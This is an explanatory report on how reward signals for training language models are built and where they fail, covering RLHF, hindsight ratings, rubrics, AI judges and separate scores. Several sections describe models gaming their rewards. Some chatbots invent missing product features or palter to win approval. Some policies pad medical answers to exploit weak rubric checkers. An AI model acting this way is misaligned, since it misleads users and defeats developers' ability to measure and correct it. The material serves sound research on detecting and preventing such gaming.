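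A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF increased both approval and misleading language on another task. After this training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before. On a shopping benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

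### Judging after the consequences

More time and better tools can help a rater catch a false statement, as the Skywork annotators' results suggest, but they don't show the rater how advice will turn out. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how well things will go. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a model can therefore raise its ratings without being useful, by giving advice that makes the rater's guess too optimistic.

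Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. A chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products and can't see all their features.
2. The customer buys one of them or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. The rater compares two such episodes with the outcomes in view, and training proceeds as usual with PPO or DPO.

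Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit separately. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $600 and $800, buying the more expensive one gives 0.75. If none of the three is suitable, an honest chatbot leaves the customer with 0, while one that invents the missing feature leaves them with −1, even though they may be happier at the end of that conversation.

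In simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real benefit fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customers and raters and supplied the outcomes.

The researchers then tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people, using ten scenarios in an imaginary shop:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
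|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with the real benefit. The chatbots also differed outside shopping, on a general benchmark for invented facts where higher scores are better. The starting model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight 0.50.

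Shopping is an easy case, since each customer had one stated requirement and learned at once whether the product met it. The results of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Simulated results can be used instead, and Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulated facts. But the chatbot could still steer customers towards options whose results the simulation overestimates. If the simulation ignored a drug's side effects, for example, hindsight ratings would reward recommending that drug.

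### Who is asking, and why

A true and useful answer can still be unsuitable for the person who asked. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) gives the example of asking why the sky is blue. A student may want an account of how light scatters, while a five-year-old may need a comparison with a flashlight. Similarly, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. If the prompt doesn't include this information, each rater has to guess, and the reward model learns from ratings based on a mix of assumptions.

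Pitis and colleagues split the error of a reward model into two parts. The error in the score gap between two answers is at most

error when given the right context + change in the gap from assuming the wrong context

Suppose a child asks about the sky, and the simple answer should score 2 points more than the scientific one. A reward model scores the simple answer 1.5 points higher when its input includes the fact that the user is a child. Without that information, it scores the answers as if for an adult and rates the simple one 1 point lower. The error is then 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect scoring and 2.5 from treating the child as an adult. Training on more comparisons without context might reduce the 0.5, but it would not give the model the missing information about the user.

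To test whether reward models can use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is preferred. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and the history of the dish if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition. When people checked 100 examples from each version of the dataset, they agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

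The right choice in these examples depends on the context, so models without it could only guess, and every one got about half the choices right. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 74.9% when given a description of the user's situation and 86.7% when given a sentence stating what the answer should contain. Further training on examples of this kind raised these scores to 96.2% and 98.5%. It also raised the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on examples from a separate dataset where context decides the choice.

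Reward models sometimes failed to adjust their scores to the context they were given. In another test, the researchers took comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to score bad answers higher than good ones. A model that followed the instruction should mostly have disagreed with users' choices. The ordinary reward model still agreed with them 64.8% of the time, the context-trained one 51.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

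Finding out the context is harder than using it. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two answers, the trained model's accuracy on Arena votes rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%, but a context written with that information can reveal which answer the user chose.

A user's past choices may be a better source for a profile. The researchers invented five users, had GPT-4 choose answers for them, and then had it infer each user's profile from some of those choices. The trained reward model correctly predicted 52.8% of the remaining choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. For one user, it predicted only 31.3% correctly without a profile, because its defaults were the opposite of that user's tastes.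 Real people are less consistent than a model playing a character, so inferring their profiles would probably take more choices.

A language model wrote the examples, mostly in English, so they also give little evidence about what people in different countries consider appropriate. Adding "the user is Malaysian" to a prompt helps only if the reward model has learned what Malaysians expect. In Chua and colleagues' study, participants often accepted several answers to the same local question.

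Raters with the same information can still understand "appropriate" or "helpful" differently, and consistency checks do not detect this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding such cases with methods from psychological testing that identify items on which groups differ even though they otherwise answer alike. Such items may need clearer wording, unless the groups really hold different values.

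### How a taste for the familiar narrows the output

Suppose users ask a model for a metaphor about time. Half its answers compare time to a river, and the other half are spread evenly over ten other images, all equally good. If raters prefer the river to any of the others 56% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.24. Training with a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the river by 11 and raises its share from 50% to 92%. With a beta of 0.05, the river's share would exceed 99%.

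The raters in this example all acted reasonably. Each compared two metaphors, so none of them could have seen the loss of variety, which shows up only across many answers.

The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* calls people's preference for conventional text "typicality bias". According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the finding is that annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would therefore still favour conventional text, and collecting more preferences of the same kind would not remove the bias.

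A bias toward familiar phrasing can be sensible for a single reader, who may find such phrasing easier to follow. The bias may narrow a model's output, but so do chance differences between the scores of equally good answers. Not every kind of training has this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also be more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

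### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They used another network to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

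For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success. So asking several models instead of one may add less variety than a user expects.

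In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) objected that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, which alone makes their embeddings similar. Among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models converge, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

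Counting ideas avoids some of the problems with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, and in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. Weaving metaphors, which Jiang and colleagues had described as a second cluster, accounted for only 3.3% of the 2,150 answers. The rest used many different metaphors, each of them rare.

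People might also choose the river most often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so even this doesn't prove that models are less inventive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them. Neither study shows how much of the similarity comes from reward training. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and they also mention shared training data and models learning from one another's output as possibilities.

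### What a reward model can learn about taste

Jiang and colleagues tested how reward models handle a variety of good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores correlated less with the ratings among answers of similar quality and among answers on which people disagreed.

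Part of this drop is unavoidable, because small errors can reverse the order of answers that are almost equally good, and an average of conflicting ratings is less certain. It is still a practical problem, because policy training uses every difference in the scores.

Reward models can still learn something about literary taste. *LitBench* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two stories readers on Reddit preferred. The best general language model in its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted the readers' choice 73% of the time, while reward models trained on such comparisons reached 78%.

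Agreement with readers measures a story's popularity on one forum, not whether it resembles earlier ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A policy trained against an accurate model of readers' tastes could have the same effect, because it would learn to write the kind of story readers prefer most often.

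### Getting variety back

Some of the lost variety is still in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. One addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The table shows the effect of these two:

| Measure | What it captures | Plain request | Reworded request |
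|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the embeddings | Roughly how many independent ways the answers vary, including wording and style | 13.8 | 44.8 (poet) |
| Share of the commonest idea | How far one idea dominates the answers that have a clear one | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | How many equally common ideas would give the same variety | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The first measure more than tripled, but the small rise in the number of ideas could be chance. The share of answers with no clear single idea also grew, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the ideas harder to count. The rewordings clearly changed how the models wrote and made them rely less on the favourite idea, but the evidence that they led to new ideas is weak. The experiment did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

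The *Verbalized Sampling* paper proposed another prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random using those probabilities. A model that always gives the same joke when asked for one has to produce others when asked for five.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers a model could think of. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. These questions test how completely a model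 can list known answers, which is easier to measure than originality but not the same thing.

Developers can also train for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods from 2025. DivPO keeps rare, high-quality answers when it selects training pairs, another method gives unusual answers more weight in the objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. All of them need information about what else the model or other writers have produced, which a single comparison doesn't provide.

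In the metaphor example, a bonus of 0.24 for every image except the river would cancel the raters' preference and leave the river at 50%. A bonus of 0.34 would cut its share to 27%. But a bonus for novelty alone would also reward nonsense, which is rarer than any good metaphor, so the developer still needs a reliable score for quality. Rewarding an unusual style can also teach a model to repeat a formula, as happened with goblins when OpenAI rewarded playfulness.

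## Can rubrics, AI judges or several separate scores replace the single score?

A reward that adds a novelty bonus to a quality score already combines two judgements. Developers have gone further by breaking quality down into written criteria, having a language model reason before it gives a score, or scoring several qualities separately. The training algorithm still needs one number for each output, so all these methods end in a single reward. They change how that reward is produced and how much of the process a developer can inspect.

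### Rubrics: a checklist for each prompt

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions in four steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
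3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checks every answer against the criteria.
4. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, full correction would take 780 units, but a doctor should start with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. Suppose that one answer explains everything at length but recommends 400 units, while another gives only the right dose and the reason for caution:

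| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the danger of correcting too fast | 0.9 | yes | yes |
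| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

Unlike a pairwise comparison, the table records why each answer got its score. But adding up the criteria lets the long answer win easily even though it gives the wrong dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, which worked better than the sum. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on an AI judge's marks without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from the model learning what that grader rewards. The study did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

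A smaller experiment in the same study shows where the gain came from:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 23.9% |
| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and using both worked best. Machine-written rubrics were as good as human ones only when the machine had a good answer to work from. Without such material, a model typically writes criteria that check only surface coherence and clarity, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Mistakes to avoid are especially hard to list in advance. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%.

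### Checklists against reward models

Most everyday requests have no reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had small models write answers of varying quality to 130,000 requests from real users. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each question, averaging 25 attempts. If a program could settle a question, such as whether a text contains a given word, its result counted too. The researchers used the weighted averages to choose the better of two answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by DPO on the pairs that differed most on at least one question.

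They compared the checklists with two public reward models and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge working without a checklist:

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
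| AI judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The Skywork model did better on the last two, which measure general conversation, so the paper's title overstates its results. The judge without a checklist mostly made the policy worse, which suggests that the gain came from the questions and not from the large model marking the answers.

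Checklists are not a substitute for safety training. Checklist scores favoured the right answer on 71.4% of the safety prompts in the original RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Checklists also shift spending from raters to computing, since marking the answers took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using five attempts per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but made the results less consistent on the hardest instructions.

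Much work since then has tried to improve the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for research reports, and its rubrics worked better as a reward than general ones written by people or specific ones written by GPT-5. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selected the relevant criteria for each medical prompt, and this produced better models than using the same criteria for every prompt or generating new ones each time. *ARES* (2026) turned documents into questions with rubrics. Training on these beat ordinary text-prediction training on documents by 6.4 points on HealthBench and 15.5 on IFEval.

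Commercial developers use rubrics too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, though the reports document them only partially. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

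### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit the model that checks the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies re-examined the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak checker, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

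The checkers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that did not contain them, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

A better checker cannot penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. In medicine, judges who had the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong checker to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for accuracy. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers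 for containing something and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out.

The way a reward combines the criteria matters as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with several rewards. Coverage in the table is the score on detailed HealthBench criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that the training did not use, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear:

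| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a disqualifying fault | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum of the criteria, the policy learned to write answers four times as long, in which the important decision was hard to find. Given only the information that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Limiting the length hardly helped, but changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss.

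In the bicarbonate example, grouping the criteria makes the wrong dose lower the score much more, but a complete calculation can still make up for it. Suppose the right dose, the reason for a partial dose and the warning form one group, and the other four criteria form a second. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. The long answer, which gives the wrong dose, drops from 0.81 to 0.51 but still beats the short one, which stays at 0.49.

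A developer can look for this problem before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes. In the medical test, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. The study does not establish why.

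Researchers have proposed other defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during training so that the policy cannot adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to identify when exploitation starts and test tools for detecting it.

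### AI judges that reason before they score

Unlike a conventional reward model, an AI judge can write down its reasons before it gives a score. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gave such a judge a fixed list of principles. DeepSeek's judge, introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes new principles for each case:

1. It reads the prompt and the answers, and writes down principles for judging them.
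2. It criticises each answer in the light of those principles and gives it a score.
3. It repeats the process several times, often with different principles, and combines the scores.
4. A second model assesses the judgements, so that poor ones count for less or not at all.

Suppose four runs give answer A scores of 7, 8, 3 and 7, and answer B scores of 6, 6, 10 and 6. B wins by 28 to 25 in total. If the second model discards the third run for misreading the question, A wins by 22 to 18.

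Drawing more judgements from DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge improved results more than switching to larger models of up to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same kind of judge for tasks that a program can't check. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, describes other systems that train together the model that writes the criteria and the model that applies them.

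An AI judge's written reasons make it easier to find out what it rewards, although those reasons may not be what determined the score. AI judges also make labels cheap, but writing several critiques takes far more computing than one pass through a conventional reward model. The RewardBench 2 scores showed that judges are not always more accurate than conventional reward models.

Taking the majority of repeated judgements reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more frequent. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three judgements is right 78% of the time. If the judge instead picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time when the shorter one is better, the majority is wrong 78% of the time in those cases.

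### The judges' own biases

AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of similar answers, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Newer judges seem more consistent. When Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge each pair 32 times in random order, an average of 91.9% of votes agreed with the majority for helpfulness pairs and 88.1% for summary pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would have averaged about 57%, so position alone can have decided at most about 19% of the helpfulness pairs and 28% of the summary pairs, and probably decided far fewer. Randomising the order stops this bias from consistently helping one answer, but it can't correct the misjudgements of length that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because an answer's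 length is the same in either position.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure, because those outputs may really be better. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of it in 2023 but had too little data to establish it. A policy can also learn what one family of judges accepts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a judge from the same family as the training judge both checked answers against the doctors' criteria. Before training, the same-family judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the criteria, and after training it did so on nearly half. Evaluating a policy with a judge from the same family as its training judge therefore makes the policy look better than it is.

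Even strong judges can disagree completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two of them compare answers from the untrained model and the rubric-trained policy, without seeing a rubric. The table gives the share of pairs in which each preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
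| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer using the first judge would conclude that training had improved nearly every answer, and one using the second would conclude that it had made nearly every answer worse.

Judges can also give high marks to text with no useful content. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the judge without a checklist gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of words from several languages. The judge with a checklist gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0, but the accompanying program, which only checked whether the text was Spanish, passed both.

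Weak AI judges give undeserved credit more often than they withhold deserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 19.8% of scientific criteria as met and 4.4% as unmet. Undeserved credit does more harm in training than withheld credit, because the policy learns to produce whatever earns it.

### Separate scores and their weights

A developer can also score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and style separately, put the scores on a common scale, and add them using stated weights. A program can sometimes score correctness, while reward models or judges score the other qualities.

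Suppose someone asks how to deal with a sparking wall socket. Answer A gives full repair instructions, B says to cut the power and call an electrician, and C is charming but partly wrong:

| | Correctness | Helpfulness | Safety | Style | Equal weights | Helpfulness first | Style first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7.25 | **8.1** | 7.5 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | **7.5** | 6.9 | 6.9 |
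| C | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7.25 | 7.2 | **8.1** |

"Helpfulness first" gives helpfulness half the weight, correctness and style a fifth each, and safety a tenth. "Style first" swaps the weights of helpfulness and style. Each set of weights produces a different winner, even though the judgements of the answers are the same.

Separate scores let the developer openly set the balance between competing aims instead of leaving it to the mix of preference labels. But the method doesn't show which weights are right, and people who disagree about which of two answers is better may disagree about the weights for the same reasons.

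A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a failure on another, as in a rubric. A developer can prevent this by setting minimum scores. Requiring a safety score of at least 6 would rule out A whatever the weights, much like the separate limit on harm in safety training. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes stricter rules, including one that gives a reward only if an answer meets every criterion and another that assesses the reasoning only after the facts have passed.

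Separate scores that come from human comparisons are also hard to combine because their scales differ. In the earlier example, the typo produced a gap of 2.9 and the security flaw a gap of only 0.2, so security would need about 15 times the weight of spelling just for the two faults to count equally.

There is less evidence on how well separate scores work in training. In one comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter judge mark answers for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, then averaged the marks. Compared with policies trained on the same judge's single mark, policies trained on this average scored higher on InFoBench (80.0 against 76.1), Arena-Hard (52.8 against 51.0) and AlpacaEval (38.7 against 33.4), but slightly lower on IFEval (74.6 against 75.2). The two methods used different instructions and scales, so separating the scores may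 not explain all of the difference. The checklist, with its own criteria for every request, did better on all of these tests except AlpacaEval.

### Why human comparisons are still needed

Rubrics, judges and separate scores all need checking against something other than another model's opinion. In the disagreement over science answers, two strong judges reached opposite verdicts, and a third model would only have added another opinion. If specialists compared 100 of those pairs, the result would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, easily enough to show which judge was closer to expert opinion. That would cost $500 at the earlier illustrative price of $5 per comparison.

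These methods also depend on human judgement in less visible ways. Mahmoud and colleagues trusted their three reference models partly because each agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The model that outperformed GPT-5 at writing rubrics for research reports was trained using human preferences. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell on criteria written by doctors while the usual score rose. An AI judge applied the doctors' criteria, so doctors have yet to confirm the size of the fall by comparing the answers themselves.

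These checks need far fewer comparisons than training a reward model does, so a developer can afford to hire raters with relevant expertise and give them more time and better tools.
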